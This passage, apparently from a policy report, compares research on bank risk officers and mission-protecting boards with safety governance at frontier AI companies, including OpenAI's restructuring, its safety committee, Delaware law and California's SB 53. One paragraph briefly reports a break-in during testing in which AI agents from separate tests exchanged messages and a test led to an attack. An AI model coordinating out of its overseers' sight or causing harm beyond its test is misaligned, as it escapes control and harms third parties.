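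The true chance of disclosure could be higher or lower. A company would benefit from showing regulators that its committee had stopped a dangerous release, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publicise their voluntary delays. But announcing this would also reveal that the chief executive had wanted to release something dangerous, so the company has a good reason to describe the delay as its own decision. A committee that wants to keep the chief executive's cooperation may also agree to let him take the credit.

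## What other industries show about executives who override their checks

Banks have employed people to restrain profitable but dangerous decisions for much longer than AI companies have. A bank's chief risk officer typically limits the risks other executives may take, and a board committee often oversees this work. Banks publish enough figures, and lose money often enough, for researchers to compare strong risk departments with weak ones.

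### Strong risk functions and smaller losses

The best-known comparison, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), uses company filings from 1994 to 2009 to score the risk functions of 72 large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Together they held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007. Four of the six features scored concern the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent member of the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

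They then compared this index with each company's tail risk, the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7% across companies. When a company's risk function was one standard deviation stronger, roughly the difference between an average company and one stronger than five sixths of the others, its tail risk was about 5% lower the following year. When they compared each company with itself over time, the difference was about 13%, enough to reduce a typical fall from 4.7% to 4.1%. Companies with stronger risk functions before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

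The index measures status and attention, not whether anybody stopped a trade. Under the study's broad definition, the share of companies with a chief risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, so every company had one when the most damaging banking crisis in decades arrived.

A strong risk function may also result from a bank's caution rather than cause it. Suppose cautious banks lose 4% on their worst days and bold banks lose 6%, whatever their risk officers do. If eight of ten cautious banks and two of ten bold ones appoint powerful officers, the banks with powerful officers will lose 4.4% on average and the others 5.6%, so the officers will look effective even though they made no difference.

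Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this possibility. Companies that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions in later years, and did not strengthen them more than other companies. That looks more like a fixed culture than like learning from a mistake. Comparing each company with itself over time removes the effect of a fixed culture, but not the effect of a change in attitude to risk that leads a company to cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year. They therefore predicted the strength of each company's risk function from how much other companies of similar size had strengthened theirs after 1998. Stronger risk functions were still linked to lower tail risk. They concluded that changing attitudes to risk could not explain the whole result, but accepted that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

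Reporting lines seem to matter too. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied which banks did best between July 2007 and December 2008. Of the 372 banks in their full sample, only about 85 large ones disclosed whom the risk officer reported to. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profits than others, and banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did worse. Simply having a risk committee, or a risk officer among the top executives, made no clear difference in most of their tests.

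Of the studies, this one comes closest to testing Schuett's argument that a board needs a source of information outside management's control. It supports his argument, with some reservations. The sample is small and covers a single crisis, and Aebi and colleagues say they had no valid statistical method for showing that the reporting line caused the results. They also found that banks with more independent boards did no better, and sometimes did worse. One explanation they give is that boards had pushed management to take risks that shareholders wanted at the time. A direct reporting line therefore helps only if the board is willing to listen to warnings about such risks.

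### Risk officers who brought more risk

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found something close to the opposite in a study of the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010. Banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives that later helped cause the crisis. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as whether a group of homeowners repay their loans.

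The study offers two explanations. The first is that many risk officers had come to see their job as earning the highest return for a given amount of risk, rather than minimising risk, and derivatives let them adjust that amount finely. Pernell explained in an American Sociological Association release that they regarded a bank's safety margins as a waste of shareholders' money and used derivatives to bring risk "up to the edge of allowable limits". The second is moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to be irresponsible afterwards, so other managers worried less about risk once the bank had appointed somebody to handle it.

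Risk officers with the same title can do quite different jobs. In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes distinguishes "compliance champions", who make sure a bank follows the rules, from "business partners", who help it make decisions. A business partner hears about plans earlier and may influence them more, but also has more reason to want them to succeed.

The finding has its own selection problem. A bank that planned to expand into complicated products had an obvious reason to hire a risk officer first, so the plans may have caused the appointment. Holding more derivatives also doesn't necessarily mean losing more money, since banks use some derivatives to protect themselves.

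### What happened when the law required the roles

The best way to separate a role's effect from a bank's character is to study banks that were required to create the role. The Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in 2010 in response to the crisis, required publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion of assets to have a board risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer.

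*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared banks that had to create risk committees and risk officer roles with banks that already had them. It also compared banks just above each size threshold for the requirement with banks just below it, which should be similar in most other ways. The risk committees had no detectable effect on risk in either comparison. The first comparison found weak evidence of slightly more risk after banks added risk officers, and the second found no effect.

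Risk fell at banks generally after the law passed, but not because of these roles. Dodd-Frank also brought stress tests and limits on trading, which may have reduced risk more. The study can't rule out that these measures hid a small benefit from the roles, and its second comparison applies only to banks near the thresholds. JPMorgan, which was far above them, lost $6 billion on a trading strategy in 2012 even though it already had a risk committee and a chief risk officer (Bank Director, *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?*, 2012).

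Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, also found no fall in risk at banks that the law had forced to create a risk committee. Risk was lower at banks that had voluntarily created one before the law required it, especially if the members knew something about risk. Even this result is mixed, because these banks' shares fell less on the worst days but were more volatile overall.

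The researchers also interviewed the chairs of risk committees and concluded that the committees were not rubber stamps. The chairs spoke to the risk officer directly, and none described a chief executive who tried to prevent it. But they said they spent about half of their meeting time on regulators' requirements. Asked how often the committee disagreed with management about risk policy, they gave an average answer of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. That score could reflect either close cooperation or deference, and the chairs were describing their own work.

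Australia tried something closer to AI companies' written allocations. A law introduced in 2018 makes banks assign specific responsibilities to senior executives (Canestrari-Soh, 2021, *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line*). *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh, 2023) drew on a survey and 41 interviews at 15 organisations and found that executives felt more accountable and took more care. That supports Schuett's advice to give every risk an owner. However, the evidence comes from the executives and the people who report to them. It also concerns diligence, and executives can be diligent while pursuing a risk they want to take.

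| Study | What the researchers compared | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Strong and weak risk functions | Smaller losses on the worst days where the function was strong |
| Aebi and colleagues | Risk officers' reporting lines | Better results in the crisis where the officer reported to the board |
| Pernell and colleagues | Banks with and without a chief risk officer | More new derivatives where there was one |
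| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Banks forced to create the roles and other banks | No clear fall in risk |
| Stulz and colleagues | Forced and voluntary risk committees | Lower risk only where the committee was voluntary |

These findings can all be true. A bank can hire a risk officer without giving the officer any power, so a requirement to have one can achieve nothing. The index of 72 companies gives higher scores for pay, rank and an active committee, which are harder to fake. A powerful officer may also approve more derivatives while preventing the worst bets, so the same bank could count as riskier in one study and safer in another. And banks that chose to have a strong risk function were probably more willing to listen to it. Most plausibly, a strong risk function helps managers who partly want the help, but there is much less evidence that it restrains managers who don't want it.

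### When an independent risk manager fails

*Financial Risk Management*, a 2009 paper by the economists Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, presents a small mathematical model of why a risk manager with a real veto may still fail. A trader proposes either a safer or a riskier investment, and public evidence suggests which will pay off. The risk manager then learns how costly it would be to tie up the bank's money, and approves or rejects the proposal. The trader earns a bonus if the investment succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, so the trader is always drawn to the riskier one, which pays more when it works.

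The interesting case is when the evidence favours the safer investment. Let *r* be the chance that the evidence is right. The trader proposes the safer investment only if

*r* × (chance of approval) × (bonus) for the safer one

is greater than

(1 − *r*) × (chance of approval) × (bonus) for the riskier one.

The risk manager has to be so much more likely to reject the bad proposal that the bigger bonus attached to it is no longer worth pursuing.

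Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evidence is right 70% of the time. With no risk manager, the trader picks the riskier investment once its bonus is more than 2.3 times as large as the safer one's (0.7 / 0.3). Now add a risk manager who gains the same amount whichever investment succeeds, and who approves the safer proposal 70% of the time and the riskier one 30% of the time. The trader now picks the riskier investment only if its bonus is more than 5.4 times as large. If the risk manager gains twice as much when the riskier investment succeeds, they approve it 60% of the time, and most of the protection disappears.

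The last row of the table adds something the model leaves out, a chief executive who reverses half of the risk manager's rejections.

| | Safer proposal approved | Riskier proposal approved | Bonus ratio at which the trader chooses risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk manager | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Risk manager gains equally from either success | 70% | 30% | 5.4 |
| Risk manager gains twice as much from the riskier success | 70% | 60% | 2.7 |
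| Equal gains, but the chief executive reverses half of all rejections | 85% | 65% | 3.1 |

An effective risk manager in this model never has to reject a reckless proposal, because the trader does not make one. This gives some theoretical reason to think that the lack of publicly known vetoes at AI companies is weak evidence that nobody there has the power to veto. It also means that a few reversals of the risk manager's decisions can do damage well beyond those decisions, since everyone who hears of them learns that a risky proposal is worth trying.

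Landier and colleagues identify several things that make independence fail, including steeper bonuses for traders, letting the risk manager share in the gains, and riskier investments. Riskier investments have this effect even if their average return is unchanged, because the trader benefits from the larger successes while somebody else pays for the larger failures. Traders can also win leniency by offering favours, such as the prospect of a better-paid job on the trading floor. After a fraudulent trading loss in 2008, the French bank Société Générale found that a member of staff responsible for processing and checking trades had colluded with the trader.

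A bank can make independence work better by charging more to fund investments that the evidence counts against. In the model, a large enough charge always works, but the Swiss bank UBS admitted that before the crisis it passed its cheap funding on to traders without adjusting the price for how they used it. The remedy also depends on good evidence, and fails if the market prices a bank uses to judge risk understate it.

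### Lehman Brothers, MF Global and Silicon Valley Bank

Official inquiries into three failed firms describe how executives got around their risk functions without having to break a law.

Anton Valukas, the court-appointed examiner in Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, reported in 2010 that the investment bank had raised its firm-wide risk limit three times between December 2006 and December 2007, from $2.3 billion to $4 billion, as it bought more property and lent more for corporate takeovers. It had also left some of its largest investments out of its stress tests. Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, told the government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that senior people were pushing so hard that the wheels started to come off. Lehman moved her to a job dealing with regulators in 2007 and collapsed in September 2008. Valukas concluded that exceeding the limits was bad judgment but probably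 not grounds for suing the executives, because the firm had set the limits itself and management was free to change them.

Jon Corzine, the chief executive of the brokerage MF Global and a former head of Goldman Sachs, built up a very large holding of bonds from troubled European governments. The chief risk officer, Michael Roseman, testified to Congress that he had warned Corzine and the board that the firm could run short of cash. The directors raised the limit on the bonds anyway. Early in 2011 the firm replaced Roseman with Michael Stockman, who testified that he had at first found the position acceptable. The holding grew to more than $6 billion, and the firm went bankrupt that October. A 2012 report by the staff of a House of Representatives subcommittee blamed Corzine for an "authoritarian atmosphere". The staff worked for the Republican chairman and Corzine was a prominent Democrat,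 but Roseman's testimony does not depend on their judgment. His case is evidence against relying on reporting lines, because the board heard his warning and still sided with the chief executive.

For most of 2022, executives at Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer to overrule. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review found that the officer stopped doing the job in April and that the bank did not have a replacement until around the end of the year. Interest rates were rising quickly, which lowered the value of the bank's bonds. When the bank's models showed that it was taking too much of this risk, it changed their assumptions. It failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. The vacancy may have mattered less than the attitude behind it, since the bank's problems had begun earlier and its directors had not demanded better information.

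A vacancy does not always lead to failure. JPMorgan's risk officer once retired before the bank had chosen a successor, and the chief executive, James Dimon, filled in, according to American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence*. The article describes the bank as controlling its risks well. But for those months Dimon was doing the job of the person who was supposed to challenge him, so the bank was relying entirely on his own caution.

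Inquiries into failures are also biased towards cases where the ignored warning was right, since nobody appoints an examiner when it turns out to be wrong. Stulz (2022) argues in *Risk Management Failures* that people too readily treat every large loss as a failure of risk management, when some losses come from decisions that were reasonable at the time. This defence fits Lehman's early property deals better than its decision to keep raising the limit as the market turned.

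### A warning that Goldman Sachs acted on

Goldman Sachs had much the same information as its competitors in late 2006 but responded differently. Its mortgage traders lost money for ten days in a row that December. The losses were small, but the chief financial officer, David Viniar, called a meeting of traders, risk managers and accountants, who decided to reduce the firm's exposure to mortgages. Goldman sold many of its holdings over the next few months and then bet heavily that the market would fall.

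Several things made the warning easy to act on. Goldman revalued its investments every day, so the losses showed up in figures that traders could not easily dispute. The accountants who checked these values did not report to the traders. Viniar was a senior executive with the authority to call the meeting himself.

However, this is not a clear case of constraint, because no evidence has emerged that the chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, wanted to keep the mortgages and gave way to Viniar. Reducing the exposure was also in Goldman's financial interest. A risk function has a much easier job when it warns that the firm is about to lose money than when it warns that a profitable activity may hurt other people.

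Goldman's risk controls protected the firm very well but hardly protected its clients. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2011 that Goldman had got rid of some of its risk by selling mortgage investments to clients while betting against the same market. The firm paid $550 million in 2010 to settle a government lawsuit over one such product.

### Ben & Jerry's and Novo Nordisk

People at a few companies outside banking have the specific job of protecting a mission, which makes them better comparisons for Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation.

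When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to keep an independent board there to protect the brand's social mission. The board's independent members largely chose their own successors. Unilever controlled finances and operations, and could appoint the chief executive after consulting the board.

The arrangement lasted two decades, until the two sides strongly disagreed. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local company that would continue the sales. The board sued, a judge refused to block the deal while the case was pending, and the two sides settled. The board sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing its statements about Gaza, and later accused it of removing the chief executive without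 proper consultation. At the end of 2025 Magnum, the ice cream company that Unilever had just split off, introduced new rules for the board's membership, including a nine-year limit, which meant that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, could not stay.

Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, also answers to a body with a purpose beyond profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the company through a holding company, but supervoting shares give it about 77% of the votes. In 2025 the company was losing ground to its American competitor Eli Lilly. The foundation wanted to replace much of the board quickly, while the directors preferred more gradual change. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced they would leave. In November shareholders elected the foundation's candidates, and the foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen,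 replaced Lund.

| | Ben & Jerry's independent board | Novo Nordisk Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its power | A contract with the owner | About 77% of the votes |
| Who picks the company's top people | The owner, after consultation | The foundation, through the board it elects |
| What it can do if ignored | Sue | Replace the directors |
| Time to get a result | Years, with an uncertain outcome | About a month |
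| Money | Depends on the company's owner | Its own, from dividends and investments |

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's main advantage was that it didn't need anyone else's agreement. Some investors disliked the change but could not stop it. The Ben & Jerry's board needed a judge to agree with it, and Unilever could complete the disputed sale in the meantime. The foundation also had a successor ready who knew the business well, since Sørensen had run Novo Nordisk for 16 years. OpenAI's directors had no comparable successor ready in November 2023.

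But the foundation and other shareholders broadly agreed that the company should sell more medicine, and employees had little reason to walk out. Forcing the company to withdraw a profitable drug would be a harder test for the foundation, and the events of 2025 don't show whether it would do so. Its victory also weakened oversight, because Sørensen now chairs both the company's board and the foundation that is meant to judge it.

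OpenAI's foundation formally has a similar power over the whole board, but the two boards overlap so much that many of the foundation's directors would have to replace themselves. Anthropic's trust falls in between. It can elect four of seven directors without asking a judge, far more than the Ben & Jerry's board could do. But its members have no wealth of their own to use in a dispute, and, as at Ben & Jerry's, somebody else may be able to change the rules they depend on.

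### From banks to AI companies

Some of the banks' experience should apply directly to AI companies. A company that gives its safety lead a title without rank, access or protection will probably benefit as little as the banks that appointed risk officers to satisfy the law. The bonus calculation also applies, since safety staff who own shares are in the same position as the risk manager in the third row of the table.

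If risk officers in the derivatives study used precise limits to take as much risk as the limits allowed, AI companies may do the same with capability thresholds, by training models to just below the level that would require stronger safeguards. Product teams may also take less care because a safety team exists. No one has shown that either happens, but both would be easy to miss in a company that follows its framework.

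Other findings apply less well to AI companies, mostly in ways that make their task harder. A bank knows what its investments were worth yesterday, while AI companies have test results that experts can interpret in opposite ways and no long record of disasters to compare them with. In the model, an independent risk manager is worth much less when the evidence is poor. If the evidence is right only 55% of the time instead of 70%, the trader will choose the riskier investment once its bonus is 1.5 times as large, even if the risk manager has no stake in the outcome. Better tests may therefore strengthen a safety team's authority as much as a better reporting line would.

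When a bank takes too much risk, its shareholders usually lose first, so a risk officer can appeal to shareholders' self-interest. That appeal is weaker for severe AI risks, which fall largely on people outside the company. Aircraft makers are a closer match to AI companies because passengers die when aircraft fail, though Boeing's directors were still sued over how they had overseen safety.

Bank chief executives are also easier to remove than many technology founders. Corzine did not control MF Global's votes, so his board could have dismissed him, but he prevailed because the directors trusted him. A founder with a majority of the votes doesn't need that trust, so results from banks probably overstate what the same roles would achieve at Meta or SpaceX. Ellul and Yerramilli found a hint of this even within banking, where companies with longer-serving chief executives tended to have weaker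 risk functions.

Finally, government supervisors inspect large banks regularly, read committees' minutes and meet their chairs, so an executive who overrides a risk officer may have to explain the decision to an examiner. Any success banks have had with risk officers may be partly due to this supervision. But it does not always work. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed, and Valukas said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversaw Lehman, knew about the breached limits and tolerated them.

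## Who outside the company can enforce the written roles

Frontier AI companies have no counterpart to the government supervisors who inspect large banks. The outsiders who might hold a chief executive to the company's documents are shareholders, attorneys general, regulators who enforce a few new laws, private litigants, and testers the companies invite in. Toner, McCauley and other sceptics look to outsiders because they expect internal roles to fail under pressure. But outsiders can enforce those roles only if they learn of a breach, have the legal right to complain about it, and can impose consequences that matter compared with the value of a launch.

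### Shareholders and the oversight duty

Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are Delaware corporations, so their directors owe them an oversight duty. The directors must set up a system for reporting serious risks and act on its warnings. The company owns any claim against directors who fail to do this. A shareholder can sue on the company's behalf, but any damages go to the company, not to the shareholder or to anyone the company has hurt.

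Chancellor William Allen described the duty in *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. He called a claim for breaching it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed that a shareholder must prove either that the directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system or that they had one and consciously ignored it. Both are forms of bad faith, so directors who were merely careless or unlucky are not liable.

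For years almost every such suit failed. That changed somewhat with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people in 2015. Managers had seen tests showing dangerous bacteria, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only food. In 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed a suit against Boeing's directors over two crashes that killed 346 people. The board had given no committee the job of overseeing aircraft safety, and had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience.

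An AI company whose board never heard the results of its cybersecurity tests would look a lot like Blue Bell. The oversight duty therefore gives directors a personal reason to want the reporting lines that Schuett recommends, but much less reason to heed what they hear. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts presume that directors who informed themselves and had no conflict of interest acted in good faith. Citigroup's shareholders faced this rule in 2009, when they sued over the bank's mortgage losses. The court distinguished misjudging a business risk from failing to stop the company breaking the law. If OpenAI's directors read an objection from the Safety Advisory Group, discussed it for an hour and let the release proceed, a court would probably leave their decision alone, even if it turned out badly.

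In January 2023 the judge Travis Laster extended the duty of oversight to officers, the senior managers below the board. Shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's, of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. Laster held that officers must watch for problems in their own area and report serious ones upwards, and that a chief executive's area is the whole company. A head of safety who hid an alarming test result from the board could therefore be liable. Five weeks later Laster dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors, who had responded to the warnings, though imperfectly.

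These suits also come late. Boeing's directors settled more than two and a half years after the second crash. Shareholders usually need internal records to make their case, and a 2025 change to Delaware law limits them in most cases to formal board papers. Companies can also leave Delaware. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, and Texas has since let listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares before bringing such a suit. No court is known to have ruled on an oversight claim about severe AI risks.

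### A public benefit that the public cannot enforce

Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit against its stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

Anthropic's listing therefore made such a suit far easier to bring. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of the company is worth $30 billion, but anyone who owns about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83 now meets the $2 million threshold. OpenAI is still private, so suing still requires 2%. Not For Private Gain (2026) put the value of the foundation's 26% stake at close to $200 billion, which would make 2% worth about $15 billion. Only the foundation and a few large investors can sue.

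A shareholder who gets to court still has a weak case. Directors satisfy the duty to balance if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. Unless the company's charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance is not bad faith, which makes it very hard to win damages from the directors. There is no well-known ruling that a board has breached the duty.

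Under the statute, directors also owe no duty to members of the public merely because the company's conduct affects them. This makes some sense, because a release might speed up research into one person's disease and help a criminal attack another person's hospital, and directors who owed a duty to both could face a lawsuit whatever they decided. But it also means that the people who would suffer most from a dangerous model cannot enforce the provision that mentions them, which leaves enforcement to people who usually profit from releases. Morley and colleagues describe Anthropic's trust as serving a purpose rather than particular beneficiaries, so members of the public cannot sue its trustees for neglecting that purpose either.

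Shareholders of ordinary companies have even weaker grounds to sue. James McRitchie, who owned shares in Meta and many other companies, argued in a lawsuit that Meta's directors should consider the harm its products did to his other investments. Laster dismissed the suit in 2024, holding that directors serve shareholders as investors in that company.

### How two attorneys general changed OpenAI's plan

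OpenAI was more exposed to outside pressure than its competitors because a charity controlled it. Charities have no shareholders, and donors can rarely sue over how a charity behaves, so American states rely on their attorneys general to oversee them. OpenAI's nonprofit answered to two attorneys general, Kathleen Jennings in Delaware, where it was incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it operated.

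In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The nonprofit would receive shares and spend its money on health care, education and science, but would lose control of the business. The Japanese investor SoftBank could cut its planned investment by up to $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. Former employees, legal scholars and campaigners asked the attorneys general to intervene.

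OpenAI gave up the central part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with both offices, and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Still, in a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it was complying fully with its legal obligations and that many of the critics' arguments would "collapse under a fair account of the facts". In October, the two attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised restructuring. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the result protected the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly to hand out grants.

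This is the clearest public case of outsiders constraining the leaders of a frontier AI company. OpenAI's leaders had announced a plan that two officials could have fought in court, and the leaders gave up the part that would have freed them from the nonprofit. Musk was also putting pressure on them by suing over the same plan. OpenAI still got much of what it wanted, including an end to the cap on investors' returns.

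The attorneys general had unusual leverage because OpenAI needed assurance by a deadline that they wouldn't object. OpenAI doesn't need a state's consent to release a model, so to challenge a release, the same officials would have to discover a problem and start a case themselves.

### What the agreement with California requires

Bonta recorded his terms in a contract, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). As long as the foundation holds a special class of share, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets or create other shares that vote on directors.

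On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than a public benefit corporation's ordinary duty to balance interests. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and can halt a release even if the release meets the company's own thresholds. The company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions that concern safety. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that he expected the committee to have a "pretty active role".

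Other terms are less firm. OpenAI has not published its contract with the committee or explained what counts as a safety and security issue, so outsiders can't tell which decisions the rules cover. Under the agreement, the committee will continue to have its authority, but any material change to that authority requires advance notice, which suggests that the foundation may change it. The foundation must also give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to weaken its own rights over the company, but Bonta can't veto the change. If he objected, he would have to go to court in San Francisco, and the agreement sets no penalty for a breach. The agreement applies only to the foundation and the state, so an employee who saw the company bypass the committee could tell Bonta but could not enforce the agreement.

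The committee appears to use its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, had declined to discuss this with a reporter, but in May 2026 he had to answer under oath as a witness in Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain reports that he testified the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had delayed others by asking for more information before its final review. He recalled no pushback when it used its authority.

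Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that a safety committee at a frontier company affects releases. It doesn't show that the committee stopped something the chief executive wanted, because nobody has named the models, said how long the delays were or described what Altman thought of the delays. The lack of pushback may mean that management agreed with the committee, or that it saw no point in arguing with people who could insist on the delays.

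The committee's part in the Hugging Face break-in is less clear. OpenAI assigned it to oversee the investigation afterwards. But in May, staff had already noticed agents from separate tests exchanging messages. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test that led to the attack and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee at the time. A right to halt releases is also of limited use against accidents during testing, which takes place before release.

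### Directors who serve on both boards

Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. They may consider profit when they decide on a price or a new office, but not when they decide on a safety question. A typical release raises both kinds of question, and nobody can check which considerations a director had in mind. To address this, the agreement provides for yearly training on the directors' duties, given by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

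Some directors have other ties to the business. Not For Private Gain points out that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to feature on its website.

A director who serves only on the foundation's board still has some conflict of interest. The foundation's stake is worth close to $200 billion, so a 1% fall in the company's value costs it about $2 billion that it could have spent on medical research. A director could therefore sincerely believe that a profitable release would serve the mission. Bret Taylor chairs both the foundation and the company. At Musk's trial, he described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety, which leaves out the committee whose job is to overrule the company.

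The committee's members work part-time and have no publicly known staff of their own. Under the agreement, the company must give the foundation whatever people and resources it reasonably requires. If the two disagree about the amount, the foundation's board decides, so the foundation already has the power to fix any staff shortage on the committee.

One precise term of OpenAI's restructuring has worked as intended. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that the restructuring was conditional on the foundation having, within a year, at least two directors who were not on the company's board. Kolter was the only one until Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. Because the term specified a number and a date, critics could easily monitor it, and missing it would have been awkward for OpenAI.

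### New laws in Europe, California and New York

A company that signs the European Commission's code must describe in its safety framework how it allocates responsibility for severe risks. It must also keep track of key decisions in its risk management and give this information to the Commission's AI Office on request. The AI Office could therefore find out that an executive overruled a safety team, which a shareholder could not easily do. The Commission also lists, among the signs of a healthy risk culture, that a company does not retaliate against people who report severe risks to the authorities.

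The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it must show compliance in another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not use enforcement powers such as demanding information or ordering a recall until a year later. The experts who led the drafting warned that the AI Office needed many more specialists, and supported a proposal for 100 staff in its safety unit.

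California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies to developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The framework must describe the company's thresholds and safeguards, and the internal governance practices that make sure staff follow them. If the company changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

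The words "comply with" make a published framework legally binding. An analysis for the California Legislature confirms that a company can be penalized for failing to follow its own framework. This may also help shareholders, because Delaware's business judgment rule protects directors who take risks, but not directors who knowingly let a company break the law. If a framework has legal force in California, directors who knowingly let the chief executive ignore it would be in a much weaker position. No court has yet ruled on that argument.

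New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. Illinois has enacted a similar law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
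| Who enforces it | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Penalties on frontier companies known by early December 2026 | None | None | Not yet in force |

SB 53 also protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. They can sue over retaliation, but a court can award them only their legal fees and an order against the company (Regulatory Oversight, 2025). The protection does not cover talking to an outside evaluator such as METR, which Korbak believes is why he lost his job at OpenAI.

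### California's first investigations

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged breach was embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The law lets a company choose and change its own plan, and requires only that the company follow the plan and describe it honestly.

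*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a more detailed complaint that the group made in September. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to satisfy SB 53 and the European code. The framework names four risks and sets out three tiers of danger for each except harmful manipulation. One of the risks with tiers is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. But OpenAI's safety reports for three later releases, including Astra, gave no tiers. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied.

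The framework's wording makes the complaint harder to win. OpenAI promises to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of the tiers for loss of control exploratory, so it could argue that it never promised a published tier for every model. But SB 53 separately requires a summary of each catastrophic risk assessment when a new model is released, and it would be odd if a company could meet that requirement while omitting one of the four risks its own framework names.

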